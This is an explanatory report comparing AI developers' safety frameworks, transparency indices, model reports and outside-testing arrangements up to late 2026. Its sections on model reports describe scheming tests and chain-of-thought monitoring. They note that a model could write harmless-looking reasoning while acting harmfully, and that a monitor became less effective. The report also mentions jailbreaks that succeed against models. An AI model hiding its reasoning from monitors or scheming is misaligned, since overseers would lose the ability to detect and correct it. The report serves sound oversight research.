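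OpenAI sets three aims for safeguards against misuse of a High model. The model should resist jailbreaks, the company should detect harmful use, and it may restrict some abilities to users it has vetted. OpenAI lists "potential safeguards" without firmly committing to them. None of the twelve companies, including OpenAI, gives a figure for how well its safeguards must work. A measurable standard might be that fewer than 1% of jailbreak attempts succeed, which an outside tester could try to confirm.

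OpenAI commits to halt further development at the Critical level, but not to withdraw a model already on the market. It also allows itself to judge its safeguards partly by what competitors do.

At OpenAI, staff write one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. Both go to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership then decides, and may accept the remaining risk or act without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

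This shows who is supposed to be consulted, but not whether OpenAI's leadership has ever overruled the group or the board has ever reversed a decision. The Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI remove the leadership's ability to overrule the group.

OpenAI also promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results for each tracked risk and its reasons whenever it makes a major release. That promise is the easiest to check, because readers can see whether the information has been published. It is harder to establish whether a developer has put its framework into practice. Anthropic told the institute in a survey that it had fully implemented most of the safeguards in its framework, and the institute recorded the answer.

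### How twelve frameworks scored

SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies' risk management, carried out the most detailed assessment of the twelve frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* applies 65 criteria to each company, for a total of 780 scores. SaferAI adapted the criteria from older dangerous industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gave 0% where a company did not mention a practice and 100% where its text was exemplary. Vague wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we will".

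The criteria fall into four equally weighted parts. Risk identification covers how a company finds dangers, including ones nobody has listed yet. Risk analysis covers how much danger it will accept and how it measures this. Risk treatment covers safeguards, and risk governance covers who decides and who checks.

| Part | Median | Best company | All best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
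| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

Anthropic came first, one point ahead of OpenAI. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, was third with 24%, although SaferAI had helped to write its framework. Cohere was last with 8%.

The last column combines the highest scores that any company achieved on each criterion. A company that matched all of these scores would have G42's yearly outside audits, OpenAI's advisory group, Naver's board committee and Anthropic's protections for staff who report violations. It would score 54%, three times the median, using only commitments that at least one company had already published.

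The researchers concluded that higher scores appear feasible, and the evidence for this is reasonable but not conclusive. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five leading developers, and the researchers acknowledge that such companies may find ambitious promises easier to make. A company whose models are far from dangerous may never have to keep a promise to stop at a dangerous level.

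The case that companies could do better with existing methods is most convincing for governance. Banks and airlines have used risk committees, internal auditors and dedicated risk officers for decades, and an AI company could adopt them without new science. Yet the median score for having an executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. On risk analysis, even the imaginary company reached only 39%. Nobody can reliably calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe, so a company can hardly be blamed for not publishing one.

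Nearly every company did badly on two criteria, for less obvious reasons. None committed to a process for discovering kinds of risk that aren't already on its list, and none promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference, although this would take only a one-sentence promise and the willingness to keep it.

SaferAI's researchers scored only the text of the frameworks, and they checked whether a practice was present, not how good it was. A company that set its threshold far too high would still earn points for having one.

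Scoring only the text of the frameworks also affects the ranking. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch, which also looks at other evidence, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI's researchers explain that Meta made more explicit commitments, while Google DeepMind more often wrote that it "may" do something.

### Companies can rewrite their frameworks

In the introduction to the Seoul commitments, the signatories reserved the right to change their approach as the science develops, but promised to be open about any change and give their reasons. xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks during SaferAI's study, so its researchers could see how this promise worked in practice.

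xAI's draft of February 2025 committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards. The final version, from August, said only that xAI "may" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications. The draft also included specific capability thresholds. In July xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, and in August it published the final framework without them. The order of events doesn't prove that xAI removed the thresholds because Grok 4 had passed them. But the researchers found no clear justification for the changes, so outsiders can't rule it out.

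Google DeepMind's safety framework became less precise between versions 2.0 and 3.0. One threshold had been a model that could substantially accelerate AI research, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024, but version 3.0 changed this to a substantial acceleration from "historical rates". Version 2.0 also named three internal councils that reviewed the company's decisions, which version 3.0 replaced with an "appropriate governance function". The company added a provision that lets it consider how much risk a model adds beyond what competitors' models already pose.

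Some revisions may have been sensible. A company might find that a threshold was badly chosen, or tighten its internal rules while simplifying the public text. The promise to give reasons is important because readers can judge an explanation, but without one they can't tell a correction from a quiet weakening of the framework. A company that gives no reasons has arguably broken the Seoul promise even if the change was sensible.

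Revisions can also strengthen a framework. In April 2026 Meta published a second framework with more detail on how it identifies risks. For cyberattacks, Meta now uses a model's performance on simple challenges to decide whether harder tests are necessary. The framework also covers loss of control over a model, and Meta promises in it to publish a description of how each frontier model should behave. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the Future of Life Institute's index. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, also from April 2026, added warning levels slightly below its critical thresholds.

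The institute found, however, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. Its reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost". Axios noted that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. This is a reason for caution about the grades, but the changes in wording are easier to verify because anyone can compare the old and new versions.

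### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's change received the most attention because the company had started the practice. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, but it already included an exception. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its requirements if a competitor developed a dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, because its own model would then add little to the risk.

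On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, under which the company would no longer automatically stop at a threshold. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, it would not halt work on a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has a separate appendix on competitors and distinguishes what Anthropic will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry.

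In return, Anthropic promised a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for its safety work. It also promised regular Risk Reports, some of which outside experts would review.

Anthropic's main argument was that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's reasoning that if a careful developer stops while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

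The company also reviewed what the policy had achieved since 2023. Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had written similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California and New York had adopted the idea. But developers and governments had not agreed on how dangerous particular models were, especially in biology, and government action had been slow. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member defended the new flexibility as better than "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

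The metaphor also points to the main objection. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he knew he would want to steer toward the Sirens once he heard them. A promise to pause is most useful when a strong competitor makes pausing hard, so a promise that lapses whenever a competitor catches up will lapse in the situation it was meant for.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a long critique from April 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz credited Anthropic for openly announcing that it would not keep the old commitments. But he argued that it had still broken promises others had relied on, and had made it harder for AI companies and governments to trust each other in future. He also noted that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change inside Anthropic, had not been at the company when it made the original commitments.

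Several of Anthropic's competitors also measure their risk against what others do, which makes Anthropic's argument weaker than if they had kept firm limits of their own or refused to adopt any. SaferAI's researchers point out that when one company lowers its standard, it lowers the standard for everyone who uses it as a comparison. The Future of Life Institute found a similar pattern in recent calls for an industry-wide pause. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind all supported the idea, but only if several companies stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify, and none offered to go first. The Frontier Model Forum has raised the opposite concern, that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage. Both concerns are reasonable, and a framework that one company writes for itself can't resolve either.

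It is debatable whether version 3.0 is compatible with the Seoul commitments. Under paragraph IV, a company must not develop or deploy a model if it can't keep the risks below its thresholds, with no exception for what competitors do. But Anthropic sets its own thresholds, and the commitments let signatories change their approach if they publish their reasons. Anthropic did so at length, which SaferAI's researchers contrasted with the unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind.

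### After version 3.0

Anthropic has kept revising the policy, and METR lists four versions from September 2023 to May 2025 and five from February to July 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect on 2 April. In its change log, Anthropic said it could still pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy did not require it, and that this had already been true under version 3.0. The latest version found, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), dates from 8 July.

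The new roadmap makes some of Anthropic's promises easier to track. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* archives goals that the company has completed or significantly changed, with their original wording and target dates. One goal was to build, by January 2027, a system for finding jailbreaks in Anthropic's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The system had to match the combined results of everyone in the company's bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for finding such flaws. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had succeeded. Readers can check that it met the date and did not change the goal afterwards, but they depend on Anthropic for the comparison between the system and the bug bounty program.

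On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive announced the decision in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in which he wrote that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back" (Amodei, 2026).

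Anthropic's decision shows that a company without a binding pledge may still pause, and perhaps at a lower cost than it had feared. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company's shares rose on the news, though investors may have had other reasons to buy and one day's trading is weak evidence. The pause applies only to general release, whereas the one Anthropic promised in 2023 also covered training. Because the company chose the moment itself, outsiders have no earlier threshold for judging whether it acted in time or when it should resume.

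### What the later summits asked for

The Seoul signatories had set the Paris summit as their deadline, but there is no sign that the governments in Paris checked who had met it. METR and the Midas Project did that instead. The organizers had also dropped the word "safety" from the event's name, calling it the AI Action Summit. Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, describes a gradual shift in the summits' focus, from the existential risks of frontier AI at Bletchley Park to the real-world impact of AI at New Delhi in February 2026.

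Companies made new voluntary promises at New Delhi, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta among the signatories, along with the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI. All five American companies had also signed the Seoul commitments.

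In the first commitment, companies agreed to publish anonymized, aggregated findings about how people use their systems, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* reports that the Indian government wanted evidence for policy on jobs, skills and productivity. Such findings could be valuable to an economics ministry, but they would provide little evidence about whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

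Under the second commitment, companies are to strengthen their evaluations in different languages and cultural settings. IAPP's *Notes from Asia-Pacific region* describes the aim as making AI work well for more of the world. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls the requirement clear but nonbinding and credits it to years of research and advocacy.

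This commitment is more relevant to safety than its title suggests. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer the same request in a language that its developer tested less thoroughly. If companies include dangerous requests in their multilingual evaluations and publish the results, the New Delhi commitments could fill a gap in the Seoul frameworks. But companies could also satisfy the wording by testing only how well a model translates or answers everyday questions in Hindi.

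## Reports published with new models, and how complete they are

A safety framework describes what a company plans to test before it releases a model, and the model report gives the results. Google released its flagship model in March 2025 without a model report.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the date of release

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 as an "Experimental" model. On 2 April a spokesperson said that Google DeepMind had tested it before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later the report had not appeared, and Fortune (2025) described this as an apparent violation of promises to the US government and international bodies.

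*Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, records that Google published a model card on 16 April, by which time the model was available as a "Preview". PauseAI considers the Preview and Experimental versions essentially the same. According to the timeline, the card did not mention any testing by outsiders. Google added a reference to "third party external testers" on 28 April but did not identify them then or in its technical reports over the next two months.

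Whether the card was late depends on what counts as a release. Google published it 22 days after 25 March, when the public could first use the model, but it was more or less on time if the Preview counts as the release. The Seoul commitments require companies to assess risks before release but set no date for publishing the results. PauseAI says only that Google violated the "spirit" of that paragraph.

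The earlier date makes more sense for a safety report. Someone who wants help with a weapon can use an experimental model just as well as a finished one, and if experimental models didn't need a report, a company could delay its report by keeping the label. A small trial before the full report might be reasonable, since the company may learn things that belong in it, but anyone could use Google's experimental version.

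PauseAI's complaint about outside testing is stronger. Under paragraph VIII of the Seoul text, a company must explain what part outsiders play in assessing its models, and it can comply by saying they play none. According to PauseAI's background paper, Google did not say whether governments had taken part, even when reporters asked.

On 29 August, 60 UK parliamentarians raised both complaints in an open letter that PauseAI published. They accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments (Nolan's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (2025)). The signatories, who included former defence secretary Des Browne, warned that Google's conduct "sets a dangerous precedent", according to TIME. They asked Google to clarify what it had promised about deployment and government testing, and to publish a timeline for safety reports on all future models (MLex's *Google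 DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers* (2025)). A timeline would have let outsiders check each report against a date, filling the gap in the Seoul text.

Google answered the question about governments five months late, when it told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute only after the release on 25 March. The institute therefore could not have found a problem before the public had access.

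Fortune reported that OpenAI had also been late, publishing the system card for its Deep Research model weeks after the launch. No law at the time set a deadline for such reports, so both companies risked little more than criticism.

### What the fuller reports of 2026 contain

The leading developers now report a good deal about their tests. The Future of Life Institute found in its 2026 index that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all documented their tests for dangerous abilities and how they tried to draw those abilities out. They tested "helpful-only" versions of their models, which comply with requests that the public version would refuse, and gave the models extra software tools. They also had arrangements with outside testers. Reviewers for the index thought OpenAI covered the broadest range of risks. One reviewer singled out Anthropic for its tests of autonomous research and of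 scheming, in which a model secretly works toward goals its developer did not intend. Google DeepMind's model cards were slightly less detailed.

Some reports also cover chain-of-thought monitoring. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A person or a second model can read it for signs that the model is cheating on a task or planning something harmful. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking was the first to report, as part of a standard release, how much reading the chain of thought helps a monitor. OpenAI reported on this again for GPT-6 Astra and disclosed that monitoring had become notably less effective. Such a result is unwelcome for a developer, so its disclosure gives readers some reason to believe that the report isn't only marketing.

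Suppose a developer claims that it would notice its model misbehaving because it monitors the chain of thought. To test that claim, a reader would need several pieces of evidence:

- How often the monitor catches misbehavior with the chain of thought and without it. If it catches 90% of cases with the text and 60% from the model's actions alone, the text is worth 30 percentage points.
- How often the monitor raises a false alarm. A monitor that flags everything will catch every case.
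- Whether the written reasoning reflects what actually produced the answer. Researchers call this faithfulness, and without it a model could write harmless reasoning and still do harm.
- What kinds of misbehavior the test included, and whether the model had any reason to hide them.

Google DeepMind has published detailed results for Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic reports scores for faithfulness, for legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) and for how much the text helps a monitor, but it defines and measures them differently from OpenAI. If one company reported a gain of 30 points and the other a gain of 20, the difference might come entirely from the tests. A decline between two models from the same developer is easier to interpret, as long as the developer kept the test and the monitor the same.

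One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute was more skeptical and called chain-of-thought monitoring "an untrustworthy post-hoc fine-tuning method". The objection is essentially that a model's chain of thought may not reflect its true reasons. A high score for the monitor would not resolve this unless the test included cases in which those reasons were known.

### Checking a claim against a reporting standard

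Several fields of science have dealt with incomplete reports by agreeing on checklists. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed one for AI in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. STREAM covers benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) on chemical and biological dangers. It has 28 criteria in six groups, but some are alternatives, so no single test has to meet all of them.

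A typical claim in a model report is that a new model would not help a novice much in making a biological weapon, because it scored below experts on a benchmark about laboratory work. Under STREAM, a reader could ask:

1. *Threat relevance.* What does the benchmark have to do with making a weapon, and what score would have led the company to the opposite conclusion? The report should also give a sample question and answer.
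2. *Construction and grading.* How many questions were there, who wrote the grading rules, and did people or another model apply them? OpenAI's report on its o3 model used an existing benchmark, ProtocolQA, but replaced the multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic. That was a sensible change, but readers can't compare the result with earlier scores unless they know exactly what OpenAI did.
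3. *Elicitation.* Which version of the model did the company test, and were its safeguards on? A model that refuses to answer gets a low score, even if a jailbreak would later reveal that it knew the answers.
4. *Performance.* How many times did the company run the test, and how much did the results vary? For a dangerous ability, the best run may be more important than the average.
5. *Baseline.* Who were the experts, how did the company recruit them, and did they take the same test under similar conditions?
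6. *Interpretation.* What did the company conclude, did anyone disagree, and how much time was there to study the results before release?

The question about time is unusual for a reporting standard, but useful here. McCaslin and colleagues point out that developers write these reports on aggressive commercial schedules. If the final results arrive just before a launch, staff have little chance to act on them, however good the tests were.

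Some of these details could help an attacker, particularly the sample question. Under STREAM, the developer leaves them out, shows them to an independent body such as a government institute, and prints a statement from that body in the report. This should be practical for the larger companies. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compared three model reports from that spring with STREAM, notes that several developers already share many details of their tests with such institutes. The argument for also publishing whatever is safe is that a wider range of experts could then suggest improvements to the tests.

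STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a company that described a bad test thoroughly would do well on the checklist, although readers would have enough information to see that the test was bad. Benchmarks are also less direct evidence than uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people carry out a task. Anthropic described an uplift trial in its 2025 report on Claude 4, but the Future of Life Institute found none for any of the flagship models it assessed in 2026. Developers may therefore be reporting their benchmarks in more detail while running fewer of the most informative tests.

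### Changes after the report

A model report describes a model at release, but developers often change the model afterward. *Silent Updates* (2026) scored nine companies on what they disclose about such changes. The average score was 16.4 points, or 44% of the maximum, and scores ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI.

*Silent Updates* also looked at seven hosts, companies that run other developers' models for customers. Six met three of the four criteria. Hosts fell short mainly in telling customers when they had altered a model, for instance through quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to make it cheaper to run. Anyone relying on a safety result from the original report needs to know whether they are using the model that was tested.

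### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The longest-running attempt to measure what AI companies disclose is an annual index by researchers at Stanford and other universities. It covers large general-purpose models, which the researchers call "foundation models", and scores each company on 100 indicators worth one point each. In the latest edition, 34 indicators concern the resources used to build the model, such as data and computing power. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its risks, and 36 concern its distribution and use.

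| Edition | Companies | How the researchers got the information | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Searched public documents | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Companies submitted reports | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers compiled six | 41 | 95 |

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the second edition, used the same 100 indicators as the first. Scores rose largely because the researchers asked companies for information and the companies supplied some that had not been public. On average, each company published new information on 16.6 indicators. AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer earned roughly half their points this way. Outsiders did learn more, but part of the rise came from companies saying for the first time that they did not use human workers to create training data.

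The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the researchers changed the indicators. The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), had said they would do so as the technology developed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) kept only nine indicators unchanged, adapted 36 and added 55. Many of the indicators are now stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do, such as "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have.

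A smaller share of the companies that the researchers contacted also agreed to submit a report, 30% in 2025 compared with 74% the year before (Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025)). One company that declined said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. The researchers compiled reports for six important companies that had not submitted their own, with help from an AI agent that searched for public documents. These six scored on average about half as high as the companies that wrote their own reports.

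That gap has two explanations. A company can publish new facts in its own report, whereas the researchers can only find what is already public. The companies that did not submit reports may also be more secretive. Wan and colleagues tested this with six indicators that depend on something already public, such as a change log or a model's weights. Companies that wrote their own reports earned 4.6 of these six points on average, and the others earned 3.5, so both explanations seem partly right. Cooperation also made a difference later in the process, when the average score rose by almost ten points after companies had seen and responded to their draft scores.

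The choice of companies had an even larger effect on the average. Only nine companies appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions. Seven of them scored lower in 2025, but IBM rose by 31 points and Writer by 16, so their average fell by only five or six points. Most of the 17-point fall in the overall average came from changes in which other companies were included. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were new in 2025 and averaged less than 22 points, while the five companies that dropped out had averaged more than 60.

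However, some companies became less open. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta published a technical report on Llama 2 that listed the kinds of behavior it restricted, but it published neither a technical report nor a comparable list for Llama 4. These examples are better evidence of a decline than the average is, because they compare the same company's disclosures on the same subject.

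Mistral's score fell the most, from 55 to 18, but the researchers had switched from a model that anyone could download to one that Mistral keeps on its own servers. Mistral also didn't write its own report this time.

The overall score is a poor measure of how much companies disclose about risks. IBM scored 95, but many of its points were for disclosing details of data, energy use and cost. Only five of the 100 indicators are specifically about risks, and another five are about safeguards in the model. On these ten, Anthropic and OpenAI each earned seven points and Google earned three, although Google scored higher than OpenAI overall.

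Twelve of the thirteen companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published an evaluation of risks when they released the model. Google, which was assessed on Gemini 2.5, did not get the point for this or for naming the outside parties it had hired to evaluate risks. Only IBM published the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat its risk tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it used. Without that, a reader can't tell whether a model solved a problem or had already seen the answer.

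A different questionnaire can produce a much higher average. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public authorities, scored the documentation of 39 models on 21 questions based on the EU's AI Act, and the average was 64%. The top ten included models from Google, Meta and OpenAI, each with 31 of 42 points, but these were models that anyone can download, such as Google's small Gemma models. A company may document such a model well and disclose much less about its flagship.

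In mid-October, Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still reported the Stanford index's 2025 results as the latest, and there was no sign of a 2026 edition.

### The AI Safety Index of 2026

The Future of Life Institute grades companies on their safety practices, including what they publish. Its summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff collected evidence from public sources and sent each company a 35-question survey, which five companies answered. xAI did not respond, for the first time since the first edition. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. The institute averaged the grades in each area, then averaged the area scores to get each company's overall score, with an A worth 4 and a C worth 2.

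| Company | Safety Index, overall score | Safety Index, information sharing | Transparency Index 2025, all 100 indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B+ | 46 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | B− | 35 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | B− | 41 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | 31 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D | not scored |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | D | 26 |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | 14 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D− | 32 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | D− | 18 |

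The scores are more useful than the overall letter grades. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just below the value of a C+, so the institute grades it a C in its table but a C+ in its text. The difference between Z.ai and Alibaba is too small to mean anything.

Every company except Meta, which got a D+ for both, got a higher grade for information sharing than it did overall. Most companies seem to find it easier to describe what they do than to convince the reviewers that it is enough. Anthropic did best, partly because it publishes both a specification of how its models should behave and its system prompts, the instructions its chatbots receive before a user types anything. OpenAI regularly reports on malicious uses of its models that it has disrupted. In the separate area of risk assessment, a reviewer found "gaping holes" in xAI's work, including a lack of data on whether its model could carry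 out AI research.

The survey also produced information that the companies' model reports may not contain. Only OpenAI explained how the timing of outside tests related to its own use of a model, saying that outsiders had finished testing only after a period of broad use inside the company. A model report can therefore accurately list outside tests done before release but leave out weeks in which staff were already using the model.

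WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) said the index showed that the leading companies had "quietly backed away" from some safety protocols. "Quietly" doesn't fit Anthropic, which announced and explained the change to its promise to pause. Many people will see only the short news item, which can't preserve such distinctions when it covers nine companies and 37 indicators.

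One reason to be careful with the grades is that the institute, by its own account, often can't distinguish a company with poor practices from one that keeps its practices secret. This matters for an overall safety grade, though not much for a grade on information sharing. A company that tested its model well and published nothing could receive the same F as one that did no tests.

Reviewers also decide for themselves how much weight each indicator deserves. This is useful because an expert can treat a missing bioweapons test as more serious than a missing watermark. But the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a C means that the reviewers agreed or that one gave an A and another an F. Publishing the grades without names would show how much the reviewers disagreed and still let them choose their own weights.

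Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are questionable. One is whether a company answered the institute's own survey. The other is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. A company could publish everything about its tests and still reject the ban, so its position belongs in a different grade.

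The index is easier to compare over time than the Stanford one, since 35 of its 37 indicators also appeared in the previous edition. The two new indicators cover safety incidents and military use. Both count toward the grade for current harms, so a lower grade there may reflect the new indicators. The institute also publishes the evidence it gave to reviewers, so readers who disagree with a grade can check it. But the institute can't independently verify what the companies say about themselves, so it has to assume that their official reports are true.

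## Outside testers that publish their results

Unlike the Future of Life Institute, METR has had inside access to a company. For about eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026, it studied Anthropic's internal data, interviewed employees and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It also found that Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates" the acceleration.

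METR could publish that criticism, but Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

### From access to publication

An outside test of an unreleased model or of internal records usually goes through five steps before the public can read about it.

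1. *Access agreement.* The developer and the tester agree on what the tester will see, for how long, and what it may publish. The developer can end the process here by refusing, or by picking someone else.
2. *Testing.* The developer supplies the model and decides how long the tester has before release.
3. *Company review.* The developer reads a draft, points out errors and asks for changes. Under some agreements, the tester can't publish without its approval.
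4. *Redaction.* The developer removes confidential information, within whatever limits the agreement sets.
5. *Publication.* The tester publishes on its own site, or the developer summarizes the result in its model report.

Time is often the tightest limit during testing. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release. It got four and cut back its assessment, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. SecureBio disclosed this under AEF-1, a standard that several testers have adopted for describing their testing conditions. According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another testing group, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. A developer can therefore weaken a test by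 limiting the time for it, even without editing the report, but disclosures under AEF-1 at least let readers see when this has happened.

The terms for the later steps were in dispute in autumn 2026. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them editorial independence. But as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Reuters also saw an existing contract that can bar a testing firm from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

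Ten days later Anthropic announced new terms. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers that Anthropic is developing, with each higher tier giving evaluators wider access and more freedom to publish. The table compares them with two of METR's earlier arrangements.

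| Arrangement | Could the company block publication? | What could it remove? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, early 2026 | Not the final report, though a company could drop out silently beforehand | Any of its own non-public information |
| METR's review of Anthropic's chapter on misalignment, October 2026 | Yes | Any part of the review |
| Anthropic's tier for narrow investigations, which includes SecureBio | Yes, because the evaluator needs approval | Anything, in effect |
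| Anthropic's tier for evaluators who receive more information | No | Some information, but the evaluator can object in public |
| Anthropic's tier for employee-like access, which includes METR | No | Narrowly defined material, with the same right to object |

In the top tier, redactions may cover areas such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what the company removed. Readers who see an objection can't judge who is right, but they know to treat that part of the report with more caution.

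These terms came too late for METR's eleven-week assessment, which Anthropic had arranged separately. It isn't clear how much the company could have removed under them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives information about computing power and training as examples of what the company can't share publicly. Such information is probably close to what METR most wanted to show.

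Developers have reason to worry about leaks. An evaluator who has seen one company's training methods might later work inside a rival. The companies and evaluators therefore discussed having staff watch embedded teams and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. Testers can also be hacked. METR's *Updates* list two security incidents at the group in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's systems. METR believes the attackers accessed no sensitive information. These risks justify protecting particular technical facts, but not giving a company control over the tester's conclusions.

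### What governments agreed to at Bletchley Park

State testing of frontier models grew out of a non-binding agreement on 2 November 2023, the second day of the Bletchley Park summit. Ten countries and the European Union took part in the session, but China did not. Rishi Sunak, then the UK prime minister, said that companies should not "mark their own homework", according to Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023).

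The companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models. Governments planned to build testing capacity and to share results with other countries where a model would be used, if they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately" (UK Government). Neither side promised the public a report on each model. In its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the UK government said only that it would seek to make its new institute's work widely available.

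That left the institute with a lot of freedom over what to publish. Its first results, released in May 2024, identified the five tested models only by color, so the public learned that basic jailbreaks worked on all five but not which company had made each one. Anonymous results can show that a weakness is common, but they put no pressure on any one developer to fix it.

### The joint reports of 2024

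In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to new models before and after release. The institute and its British counterpart then published two joint reports, each of which named the model and its developer.

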